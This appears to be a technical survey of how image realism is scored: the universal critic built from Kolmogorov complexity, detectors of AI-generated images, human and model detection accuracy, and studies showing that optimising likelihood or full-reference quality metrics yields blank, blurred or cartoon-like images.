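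Ten tosses of a fair coin are enough to see how this works. Let S consist of "always 0" with weight ¼, "always 1" with weight ¼ and P with weight ½. P gives every sequence a probability of 1/1,024. For ten zeros,

S(x) = ¼ + ½ · 1/1,024

Dividing by P(x) gives 256.5, whose logarithm is about 8 bits. Neither constant alternative can produce 1100010100, so for that string S(x) is half of P(x) and U is −1.

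These scores also express the probability that P produced the data. The list gives P an initial probability of ½, which falls to 1 in 513 after ten zeros and rises to 1 after 1100010100. In general, U(x) equals log π minus the logarithm of this updated probability, where π is the weight of P. The lower the score, the more likely x came from P.

Most people would find the sequence 0101010101 suspicious, but it also scores −1 because no alternative on the list covers it. Adding "alternate, starting with 0" and giving all four entries a weight of ¼ changes the scores as follows.

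| Sequence | −log P(x), in bits | U with the first list | U with "alternate" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0101010101 | 10 | −1 | 8.0 |
| 1100010100 | 10 | −1 | −2 |

### Kolmogorov complexity

A short list will always miss some distributions, so Theis uses the longest possible list, which contains every distribution that a computer program can describe. Each program is a finite string of bits, so they can all be numbered. The weights have to shrink along the list to keep their sum finite, and a natural choice gives shorter programs more weight.

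This mixture has a close connection with description length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A thousand zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A thousand fair coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the results. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the coding theorem that links the two ideas: K(x) equals −log S(x) up to a constant, for a mixture built from all programs. Theis therefore also writes the universal critic as

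U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

The first term is the length of x in a code designed for data from P, and the second is the length of its shortest description of any kind. U is the number of bits that the shortest description saves. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that any regularity in data can be used to compress it. If x has a regularity that P does not account for, some other description will be shorter, so saved bits are evidence of such a regularity.

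An example with made-up numbers shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose a perfect model of photographs needs 2,000 bits to encode a blank picture, 500,000 for a street scene and 2.5 million for static. Ranked by probability alone, the blank picture would come first. But a program of perhaps 100 bits can print it, so its U is about 1,900. Writing down the static directly takes about 1.57 million bits, at 8 bits per number, so its U is about 930,000. For the street scene, no program is likely to be much shorter than the model's own code, so its U is around zero or below. The critic therefore rejects the blank picture, which is far more probable than a photograph, as well as the static, which is far less probable.

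Algorithmic information theorists call U the randomness deficiency. If P describes x correctly, a code designed for P should turn x into bits that look like fair coin tosses, so asking whether x is realistic becomes asking whether those bits are random. Mathematicians have proposed several definitions of a random sequence, and Theis is encouraged that four of them, developed in different ways, turned out to be equivalent.

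U also avoids the problem of units. When the coordinates change, both densities in a ratio change by the same factor, which cancels. In the bus example, if the alternative is that buses come twice as often, the ratio of the densities is 2e^-x in the original units and 2y in the new ones, which is the same number. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, but note that the ratios require an explicit guess about where anomalies come from. For the version based on programs, *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) proves a related law that processing the data and the reference distribution with the same algorithm increases the deficiency by at most a small term.

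### Other tests inside the same score

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* defines a critic broadly, as any function δ(x) for which the average of 2^δ(x) over real data is at most 1. This condition stops a critic from giving high scores to real data too often. It also makes every critic a comparison between the distribution of real data, P, and some alternative, even if the critic's designer had none in mind. This is because P(x) · 2^δ(x) adds up to at most 1 over all x, so it behaves like a distribution Q, and δ(x) is the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x).

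One critic measures the longest run of ones. In a thousand fair coin tosses, this run is usually close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10. People who invent "random" sequences switch too often, so their runs are too short, even if they get the share of ones right. Hamdi and Gündüz explain that this critic can detect the difference, but one based only on frequencies cannot. The universal critic covers both, along with every other critic that a computer can approximate from below.

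More precisely, for any alternative Q on the list,

U(x) ≥ log Q(x) − log P(x) − log(1/π_Q)

Suppose a faulty JPEG decoder explains a blocky image 300 bits better than P does, and describing the decoder takes 100 bits. Then U is at least 200. A fault that takes more bits to describe has to leave more evidence before the critic is guaranteed to detect it.

### Why optimisation cannot run away

Section 2's search went wrong because the score gave some terrible images a lower value than any real photograph had. The universal critic rules out such extreme values. P is one of the entries in S, with weight π, and the other entries can only add to the total, so

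S(x) ≥ π · P(x), and therefore U(x) ≥ log π

With π = ½, no image can score below −1, however hard the optimiser searches.

A floor would be little use if real images scored far above it. But the average of 2^U(x) over samples of P is

Σ P(x) · S(x)/P(x) = Σ S(x) ≤ 1

so at most a fraction 2^-k of samples can score k bits or more. A score of 20 or higher should occur less than once in a million samples. In the first coin example, two of the 1,024 sequences score 8, or 0.2%, and the limit is 0.4%. With π = ½, nearly all real images lie between −1 and a few bits above zero, which leaves the optimiser almost no room below them.

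The floor depends on π, the weight given to P. If the weights depend on program length, π is about 2^-K(P), where K(P) is the number of bits needed to describe P, and the floor is about −K(P). For a model of photographs with a billion weights, that could be billions of bits below zero, too low to offer any practical protection. An engineer who wanted a useful floor would have to add the model to the list by hand with a weight such as ½. Theis leaves open how the choice of weights affects the number of images the critic needs.

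An unrealistic image can also reach the floor without going below it, as 0101010101 did with the first list. An optimiser can find such images as easily as it can find any other flaw in the score. The floor therefore limits how much a bad image can gain, but which bad images reach it depends on the choice of alternatives.

### Judging a batch

To catch the generator that keeps repeating one excellent portrait, the universal critic can take a batch of B images together. In each term of the mixture, it multiplies the probabilities of all B images under the same alternative:

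U(x_1, …, x_B) = log Σ π_n Q_n(x_1)⋯Q_n(x_B) − log P(x_1)⋯P(x_B)

The score now detects a generator that outputs the same portrait twice. If the portrait takes 500,000 bits to describe, a code based on P uses those bits twice, but a shorter description stores the portrait once and adds an instruction to repeat it. The batch therefore scores nearly 500,000 bits more than two different photographs of the same complexity would.

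To see how quickly a batch exposes a generator Q in general, keep only Q's own term in the sum. The other terms are never negative, so dropping them can only lower the score. Averaging over batches from Q and dividing by B gives

average score per image ≥ D_KL[Q‖P] − (1/B) · log(1/π_Q)

The last term is the length of the description of Q divided by the number of images. The average also cannot exceed D_KL[Q‖P], because no mixture describes data from Q better on average than Q itself does.

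Suppose Q differs from P by 5 bits per image and takes 1,000 bits to describe. For B = 1, the lower bound is 5 − 1,000 = −995 bits, which is too low to be useful. At B = 200 it reaches zero. At B = 1,000 the description length is only 1 bit per image, so the average score must lie between 4 and 5 bits. For very large batches the average score approaches the divergence, so increasing the batch size shifts the task from scoring one image to comparing whole distributions.

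In the coin example, the program that always prints 0 differs from fair tossing by 10 bits per ten tosses. Its weight of ¼ takes 2 bits off the score for the first ten zeros, leaving 8. The next ten score 10, because by then the critic has put almost all its weight on "always 0". Theis shows that a batch score is always a sum of scores for individual images, with the critic updating its beliefs after each one. (His appendix uses the opposite sign, so a high score means realistic.) He considers this a better model of a person rating a stream of images than either a fixed metric, which doesn't take earlier images into account, or a divergence, which assumes an endless supply of images.

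### Nobody can compute it

The most serious practical objection is that K(x) is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for x would require running every shorter program to see what it prints. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify all of those. S has the same problem, because it is a sum over programs.

This does little harm in theoretical work, but an engineer who wants to minimise U needs an actual number. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* can use the universal critic to prove coding theorems because only the imaginary critic, not the compression software, has to compute K. Cryptographers make a similar assumption when they prove a system secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

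An ordinary lossless compressor such as PNG can supply one. Replace K(x) with C(x), the length of the compressed file. Since C(x) cannot be shorter than the shortest description, apart from a constant for the decompression program, the new score

−log P(x) − C(x)

is at most about U(x). The error goes in one direction. A surprisingly short file proves that x has a regularity P doesn't explain, but a long file may only mean that the compressor missed one. Theis finds it encouraging that this score works well for flagging outliers in fixed datasets. Under optimisation, however, a search for low scores would favour exactly those images whose regularities the compressor misses.

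The ideal score U can exceed the practical score by more than a million bits. Suppose P is true static, and a pseudorandom generator produces a similar picture from a short seed. The program and its seed might take a few thousand bits, so U is well over a million. PNG cannot compress the picture and needs at least 1.57 million bits, so the practical score is zero or below. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) emphasizes that what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power, and in that sense the picture is random to PNG and to every person who looks at it.

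Replacing the mixture with PNG also removes the floor on the score. The inequality S(x) ≥ π · P(x) holds because P is part of the mixture, but PNG does not contain the laboratory's model of photographs. If the model encodes a photograph in 500,000 bits and PNG needs a million, the score is −500,000. An optimiser can then lower it further by looking for images that take few bits under the model and many under PNG, whether or not they look real. Mixing the two codes, with a weight of ½ each, would restore the floor at −1. Any image that PNG cannot encode in fewer bits than the model would then score between −1 and 0, so the score would penalise only faults that let PNG encode an image in fewer bits than the model. Theis asks what a differentiable counterpart of C would look like and whether it could withstand optimisation, and leaves both questions open.

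The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the coding theorem ignores differences of a fixed number of bits. These differences are negligible for very long data, but could exceed a score of 8 bits for ten coin tosses. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* points out that universality is meaningful only when the data can be arbitrarily long. There are finitely many pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so the theorem by itself cannot identify one best critic for them, and the choice of alternatives and weights matters a great deal.

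### Memorised photographs and invisible faults

A generator that has memorised a million training photographs and outputs one at random will pass the single-image critic. Each output is a real photograph, and describing the alternative, "one of these million images", takes 500 billion bits at 500,000 bits per photograph. The batch bound therefore guarantees detection only after about a million images. In practice a batch would expose the generator much sooner. After about 1,200 draws there is an even chance that some photograph has appeared twice, and a description of the batch that stores that photograph once is shorter than one that stores it twice.

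Theis thinks these photographs should pass, since a person could not tell one from a new one either. That is reasonable for a test of realism, but a developer who also needs variety, or has promised not to reproduce private photographs, would need another test.

The opposite objection is that the critic is too strict. It would reject the pseudorandom static, which no viewer could distinguish from the real thing. A compression codec that had to satisfy it might use extra bits, or reproduce the original less closely, to fix faults that nobody can see. Theis therefore treats a good score from the universal critic as sufficient but not necessary for high perceptual quality. He suggests modelling human limits by restricting S to fewer alternatives. That would require finding out which faults people notice, which Theis does not attempt.

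## Tests on fixed images: detectors, people and model likelihoods

Nobody can compute the universal critic, so people judge realism by training a detector, asking human raters, or computing an image's likelihood under a generative model. Researchers have tested all three methods many times, nearly always on fixed collections of images.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

A detector is usually a neural network trained on images labelled real or synthetic, so it learns the faults of particular generators. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of generated scientific figures, a detector named Effort was trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana. It got 97.57% right on that generator but only 28.40% on figures from OpenAI's GPT. When the training data included both generators, its average accuracy was 95.58%, so the GPT figures evidently had detectable faults that differed from Nano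 Banana's.

Detectors have become better at recognizing images from unfamiliar generators. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that CNN-Spot, a 2020 detector, scores 100% on the generator it was trained on and averages 69.6% over 19 test sets. The paper's own method, trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averages 93.8% on GenImage, a 2023 benchmark of eight generators.

Images from recent generators are harder to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors on 33 generators, none of which appear in the study's training data. The table shows percentage accuracy for B-Free, an existing detector used as released, and FOX, which was trained for the study.

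| Generator | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Midjourney v5 | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| Z-Image | 75.6 | 83.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.2 | 72.9 |

None of the twelve detectors got more than 78% right on either GPT-Image model. A higher version number doesn't always mean the images are harder to detect, since B-Free did better on GPT-Image-2 than on GPT-Image-1.5.

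A detector's score can therefore depend heavily on the benchmark. In *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025), the detector SAFE scores over 95% on three benchmarks and about 50% on three others. The paper's own method is steadier, averaging 90.4% over 55 test sets. *DetectZoo* (2026) reran 15 detectors on five benchmarks, and all 15 did much worse on Chameleon, a collection of high-quality synthetic images, often scoring close to chance.

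General-purpose models that read both images and text can act as detectors without special training. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six of them on synthetic faces from seven generators. On average, they detected only 50.4% of the faces made by Gemini 3.

### Removing the shortcuts

A detector can also do well for reasons that have nothing to do with realism. If a benchmark's photographs are mostly holiday snaps and its synthetic images are mostly fantasy art, a detector only needs to recognise the subject. *REALIS* tries to remove such shortcuts. One model described each photograph, another turned the description into a prompt, and three or four of 42 generators made images from the prompt. *REALIS* applied the same quality filters to real and synthetic images. It kept each photograph in the same split as its synthetic counterparts, so no scene appears in both the training and the test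 data.

For the hardest subset, REALIS-Expert, they summarised every image in 12 numbers, estimated how densely real and generated images occur around each point, and kept images for which the two densities were similar. This estimate resembles the density ratio in the universal critic, but it only weakly predicts which generated images fool detectors. Detectors made fewer mistakes on generated images where the densities differed more, with a correlation of only −0.15. The 12 numbers leave out fine pixel patterns that a detector may still use to recognise a generator.

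Finally, the researchers put copies of the test images through one to five random processing steps, such as recompression, blur or added noise, because images online have usually been processed in similar ways. The results for RINE, one of the 35 detectors tested, show how much each change matters. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

| Test images | RINE as released | RINE trained on REALIS |
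|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| REALIS-Expert | 0.547 | 0.851 |
| REALIS-Expert, processed | 0.443 | 0.634 |

Training on REALIS helps a great deal with unprocessed images, but the best retrained detector reaches only 0.752 on processed ones. Much of the loss comes from false alarms on real photographs, which would be a serious fault in a realism score, because recompressing a real photograph does not make it fake. Deliberate attempts to evade detection lower accuracy further.

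A detector's familiarity with a generator doesn't fully explain how easily it catches that generator's images. Playground v2.5 was absent from the REALIS training data, yet the retrained detectors caught its images more easily than those of several generators they had trained on. A detector can also rank images well and still miss most of the synthetic ones at its default threshold. On one version of the generator FLUX.1, the detector DMID has an AUC of about 0.92 but flags only 35% of the synthetic images. The ranking matters more for a realism score, because an optimiser compares images and doesn't need a threshold.

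### How well people do

Recent studies of human judges report accuracies from near chance to about 85%. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits from a pool of 210 that mixed photographs with versions made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The average accuracy was 85.2%, and people using a computer did 3.65 percentage points better than people using a phone. In a later analysis of the data, accuracy fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to about 66% for people in their sixties.

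Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a very different result from a similar task. The 165 participants completed 233 sessions of 20 images each and averaged 54% accuracy, the same as Epoch AI's figure for recent generators. The choice of images probably accounts for much of the gap between this result and Kim and Kim's. Pavão picked 120 difficult images, with the synthetic ones from Midjourney, whereas Kim and Kim's participants saw a less selective pool and practised on four labelled examples first.

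In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of synthetic images and 74% of photographs on average. The share who were right ranged from 32% to 99% across individual synthetic images and from 28% to 92% across photographs, so 72% of the people who judged one real photograph thought it was fake. Realism scores are usually checked against human ratings, but a score that agreed perfectly with these participants would reject some real photographs.

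People's willingness to call something fake also affects detection rates. *DF26* (2026), a study of generated video, found that viewers called 25.2% of clips from the hardest-to-detect generator fake, along with 24.0% of real clips. Viewers who couldn't tell the two apart would call both fake equally often, so a detection rate below 50% doesn't by itself mean they did worse than guessing. Their accuracy, averaged over real and generated clips, was 50.6%, almost exactly chance.

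Some AI models now do better than people at this task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 198 of the portraits to 19 models that can read images. They gave equal weight to real and synthetic portraits, as in the human test. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties.

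Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 synthetic portraits but also flagged 22.7% of the photographs, which lowered its score to 88.6%. With these error rates, a model checking 1,000 portraits of which only ten were synthetic would find all ten but wrongly flag about 225 photographs. Kim and colleagues also report d′, which measures how well an observer separates the two kinds of image regardless of which answer the observer favours. Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.13, compared with about 2.4 for young adults. People of all ages showed almost no bias towards either answer.

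The models' answers were less stable than these scores suggest. When the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples at the start, about a quarter of the answers across the 19 models changed at least once. Some of that was random variation between runs, but a realism score would still be awkward to use if it varied between runs for the same image.

### Likelihood as a score

Detectors need examples of the fakes they should catch, while computing likelihood requires only a model of the real data. This made likelihood attractive for finding images from outside the training distribution, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the method could fail badly.

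Researchers trained Glow, a type of generator that can compute an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured −log₂ p(x) on new images and divided it by the 3,072 pixel values in each image, so a lower score means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value. Photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, averaged 2.389, although the model had not been trained on any. The difference is about 3,300 bits over a whole image. Likewise, a model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave higher densities to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to new pictures of clothing. Two other types of generator behaved the same way, and for Glow the problem was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

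The reverse didn't happen. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as it should. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the asymmetry with a formula from earlier work. If P is the training distribution, Q the outside one and M the model, then the average log-likelihood of images from P minus that of images from Q is

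D_KL[Q‖M] − D_KL[P‖M] + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy. The first term favours P when the outside images are very different, and the second is small if the model is good. But if the outside images are much less varied than the training images, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh the rest.

The biased coin from the previous section shows this with a perfect model. For a faulty program that prints only ones, D_KL[Q‖P] is 971.4 bits, H(Q) is zero and H(P) is 999.7 bits. D_KL[Q‖P] + H(Q) − H(P) is therefore −28.3 bits, so the faulty program's output gets the higher likelihood.

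Kim and Yoon also ran an experiment in which the likelihood model received pure noise instead of the test images. A separate network measured how closely each image resembled the training set, and the less it did, the stronger the noise. The resulting likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUC of 0.994, but the resemblance measure alone reached 0.995. The likelihoods reflected only the strength of the noise, so they added nothing to the resemblance measure.

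### Subtracting the file size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) suspected that likelihood mostly measured how simple a picture was. To test this, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks, ending with a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across twelve datasets, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10.

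They therefore subtracted the file size:

−log P(x) − C(x)

This is the practical score from the previous section, with high values for outsiders. They interpret it as a likelihood ratio because the compressor implicitly assigns x a probability of 2^−C(x).

In their experiments, one model needed 1.19 bits per number for images of house numbers and 2.21 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. If a compressor needed 2.5 and 5 bits for them (invented figures), subtracting those would give scores of −1.31 and −2.79. The house numbers would have the higher score, which correctly marks them as less realistic.

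With the Glow model and a compressor called FLIF, the correction raised the AUC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 from 0.083 to 0.950. For handwritten digits the AUC rose from 0.001 to 1.000, and for faces from 0.621 to 0.863. File size alone was no better than likelihood, with an AUC of 0.077 on SVHN, so the useful information was in the difference between the two.

The correction helped less when images from outside the training data resembled it. On CIFAR-100, which contains the same sort of small photographs in other categories, the AUC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. With another type of model, it barely increased, from 0.526 to 0.535.

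The choice of compressor made a large difference too. The AUC on SVHN was 0.950 with FLIF but 0.787 with PNG. When the model was trained on images of clothing and had to detect handwritten digits as outliers, the AUC was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. Results vary less between compressors when whole datasets are compared. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranked datasets by complexity using several compressors and found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between the rankings.

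### What newer models changed

Kim and Yoon (2026) and *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated these tests with newer models, and the correction looks less dependable in their results. Each cell gives the AUC for likelihood alone, then the AUC after subtracting the file size. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs.

| Training images / outside images | Serrà and colleagues | Kim and Yoon | Bomatter and colleagues |
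|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.083 → 0.950 | 0.026 → 0.794 | 0.105 → 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.621 → 0.863 | 0.635 → 0.625 | 0.496 → 0.615 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | – | 0.997 → 0.991 | 0.980 → 0.729 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | – | 0.582 → 0.574 | 0.728 → 0.224 |
| CelebA / SVHN | – | 0.016 → 0.800 | 0.179 → 0.077 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | – | 0.979 → 0.341 | – |

Likelihood alone still fails on the original pair, and the correction still helps there. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.782 using PNG, close to the original study's 0.787, also with PNG. But the correction can also make a score fail where it worked before. Clothing is more complex than handwritten digits, so a model trained on digits rightly gives it a low likelihood. Clothing images also produce larger files, so the correction subtracts more for them, which makes them look more realistic.

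The two studies contradict each other on CelebA and SVHN, with a corrected score of 0.800 in one and 0.077 in the other. They used different models, and a gap that large suggests the correction depends heavily on the model, the compressor or how the researchers prepared the images.

The way images are prepared can by itself decide a test's result. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier method that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA almost perfectly (AUC 0.999) when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but performed at about chance level (AUC 0.502) when they shrank the larger images instead. The method had been detecting the blur caused by enlargement.

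A better generator doesn't solve the problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows why with a one-dimensional example in which real data follow a bell curve around 0 and outsiders follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the real data peaks at 0, so it gives −2 the same likelihood as 2, and its AUC is about 0.86. A model that peaks far to the left describes the real data very poorly, but it always gives smaller numbers a higher likelihood, which raises the AUC to 0.92. With image features, too, detection steadily improved as the model of the real data was made worse. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly found that partly trained generators mostly did better than fully trained ones.

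Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates did not agree with other measures of density or with human judgement. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, computed likelihood on the features of a pretrained network instead of on pixels, and their method detected out-of-distribution images about as well as leading methods. This approach may not work as well for measuring realism, because such features can miss fine texture, a weakness FID shares.

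Bomatter and colleagues propose keeping the generator but dropping the likelihood. Their model turns noise into images by a reversible process, so they run it backwards and check whether the image becomes proper noise. One test checks whether the resulting numbers follow a bell curve. The other looks for repeating patterns, which would mean the numbers are not independent. The blank picture that got a perfect typicality score would fail the bell-curve test, because all its numbers are equal.

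The method beats the corrected likelihood on all six pairs in the study, with AUCs from 0.671 to 0.996. It is weaker on fog and changes of contrast, and it wrongly flags some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds because the network doesn't turn those backgrounds into proper noise. Independence can also fail in ways that neither test measures, so an optimiser could find unrealistic images that pass both.

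### Picking the extremes

Bomatter and colleagues also looked at the images that each score rated highest and lowest among about 36,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The images with the highest likelihoods were simple pictures with plain backgrounds. Choosing the highest-rated of 36,000 images is a very small search, but it already finds the kind of image that likelihood overrates. Searches that adjust the pixels can raise the likelihood much further.

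Otherwise, these studies measure accuracy on known sources. They are very useful to a website operator who wants to flag images from a particular generator, provided the operator tests on images processed the way the site's users process them. They cannot show how a detector would behave as a training reward, or how −log P(x) − C(x) would behave as part of a loss. For example, Serrà and colleagues included 40,000 single-colour images, and their corrected score separated these perfectly from photographs. But all three compressors compress single-colour images well, and nobody had deliberately added regular images that they compress badly.

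## Experiments that search for the image with the best score

A search through a fixed collection can only find images already in it, so some researchers have created new images to get the best score possible. They have tried this with a generator's own density, with metrics that compare an image with an original, and with no-reference metrics.

### The densest images in a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the images that the models give the highest density. Earlier work had suggested that some samplers succeed because they avoid low-density images, which raises the question of what a sampler would produce if it sought the highest density possible.

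Karczewski and colleagues ran an ordinary sampler, which combines a pull towards higher density with fresh noise, up to a chosen point, then left out the noise and kept the full pull. If real images followed a bell curve, this method would produce the most probable clean picture that the half-finished one could become. For photographs, it is only an approximation. They also derived an exact method, but for a 256 by 256 picture each step would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as running the network once.

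Even the approximation greatly raises the density. With a model of CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same half-finished images had a higher density than the approximation's results. For FFHQ-256, a model of face photographs, the average of −log₂ p(x) fell from 1.01 bits per number in ordinary samples to −4.01 in the approximation's results. (A density can exceed 1, so this value can be negative.) Over the 196,608 numbers in each picture, the difference is almost a million bits.

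The pictures did not become more realistic. When the sampler dropped the noise early, while the image was still mostly static, it produced a blank picture. Dropping the noise later gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and dropping it near the end gave blurred photographs. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, showed the same pattern, producing cartoons and blur even though every prompt began with "A photo of". It could have behaved differently from the models that work on pixels, because it runs its diffusion process on a compressed version of the image and densities depend on the coordinates.

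Karczewski and colleagues then tested blur directly, using 192 face photographs at each of seven blur strengths, including no blur, for a total of 1,344 images. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They measured the information in each image by the size of its PNG file, and across all the images, smaller files had higher likelihood estimates, with a 97% correlation.

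That figure probably overstates how closely the two are related among ordinary photographs. Six-sevenths of the images were deliberately blurred, and blur shrinks PNG files, so much of the correlation must come from the blur. But Serrà and colleagues had also found the relationship in older kinds of generator.

The proposed explanation is that a detailed image can vary in many more ways than a simple one. Each blade of grass in a lawn can lean slightly left or right without making the picture less plausible. As with the biased coin, the probability is divided among the many detailed versions, so any one of them can be less probable than a blank or blurred picture, which has few variants.

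The approximate sampler may have missed images with even higher densities, but this hardly matters for a realism score. If a cartoon already scores far better on −log p(x) than ordinary samples of faces, an optimiser that minimises −log p(x) can produce an unrealistic image without finding the true maximum of p(x).

### Choosing a density instead of maximising it

Density can still be useful as a control. In a follow-up, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, let the user choose how dense the image should be compared with ordinary samples. Their method, density guidance, multiplies the pull in a noise-free sampler by

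1 + √(2D) · z / ‖σ∇log p(x)‖²

Here D is the number of dimensions, σ is the current noise level, and z is the position of the chosen percentile on a standard bell curve. For the median, z is 0 and the factor is 1, which gives the ordinary noise-free sampler. For the 99th percentile, z is about 2.33. At the start, when the image is pure noise, the denominator is about D, so the factor is only about 1.007 for a model with 196,608 dimensions. The sampler that produced the cartoons corresponds to a factor of 2.

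Higher percentiles give smoother pictures and lower ones give richer texture, but the subject stays much the same. The adjustment adds almost no computation, because the sampler already computes the gradient at every step. Densities far below the normal range give broken images, so both extremes are bad.

The normal range of densities also depends on the subject of the image. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigned clearly different densities to pictures of foxes and pictures of whistles. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, which trains a separate network to estimate image probabilities, also finds that these probabilities vary significantly with content. A score based on density would therefore rate one subject as more realistic than the other, even if every photograph were genuine.

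### Seventeen metrics and a known answer

Unlike likelihood, many full-reference metrics were designed to match human judgement. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a metric that agrees well with human ratings is also a good target for optimisation.

In their first test, they started with random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph, then adjusted the pixels to minimise the distance to the original photograph according to one of 17 metrics. The original has the best possible score, so a metric suited to optimisation should lead back to it.

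With all 17 metrics, the final image scored much better than the starting one. The search recovered the original image with four of them: MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales), PAMSE, NLPD and DISTS. With many of the others, the final image looked worse than the starting one, often with obvious artefacts.

Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to information that the metrics discard. Most metrics convert both images into features and compare those. If other images have the same features as the original, they also get a perfect score, and the search can't use the score to get from them to the original. The four successful metrics use injective mappings, which never give two different images the same features.

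GMSD compares how steeply brightness changes from place to place in two images, but not the direction of the change or the brightness itself, so different images can have the same features. In a simplified version with one row of pixels, a dark, steady slope of 10, 20, 30 has the same features as a bright peak of 110, 120, 110, because neighbouring values always differ by 10. The final score is the standard deviation of the similarity across the image, so if the similarity is equally poor everywhere, the score is zero, which counts as perfect.

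Discarding information often helps a metric agree with people, who don't notice every difference either. One of the failed metrics, GTI-CNN, is designed to tolerate small geometric changes. The lost information may rarely matter on a fixed collection of blurred, noisy and compressed images, but a search for the best-scoring image can combine many faults that the metric misses because they leave its features unchanged.

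### Forty-four networks

Engineers rarely need to recover a photograph they already have, so Ding and colleagues tried 11 metrics as losses for training networks on four practical tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging an image fourfold and compressing it. They trained a separate network for each combination of metric and task, 44 in total.

All the networks first trained with mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between corresponding pixel values. They then trained with the chosen metric, so the comparison shows whether that metric improves on MAE. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got the best result on that metric, so the optimisation worked as intended.

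Then 25 people compared the networks' outputs for 20 test photographs. On each trial, they saw two outputs beside the original and chose the better one. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs.

MAE beat many metrics that predict human ratings well. MAE and MS-SSIM did best at removing noise, while LPIPS and DISTS did best at the other three tasks. MS-SSIM showed no statistically significant advantage over MAE on any task, although it predicts ratings in existing databases far better.

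The order of two metrics could even reverse. On TID2013, a standard database of distorted images, VSI had a rank correlation of 0.889 with human ratings, compared with 0.670 for LPIPS. Yet for deblurring, enlargement and compression, participants ranked the images produced by training with LPIPS above those produced by training with VSI. The ratings in TID2013 cover familiar distortions such as noise and JPEG blocks, whereas training with VSI produced ripples around edges.

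The faults differed from metric to metric, and Ding and colleagues could link most of them to the way each metric works.

| Typical fault | Metrics that caused it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | The safest output resembles an average of all the possible originals |
| Ringing (ripples beside edges) | FSIM, VSI, GMSD | They rely heavily on how steeply brightness changes |
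| White dots | MAD | It compares only simple statistics of filtered images |
| Excess contrast | VIF | It normalises with the original's statistics alone, so extra contrast can improve the score |
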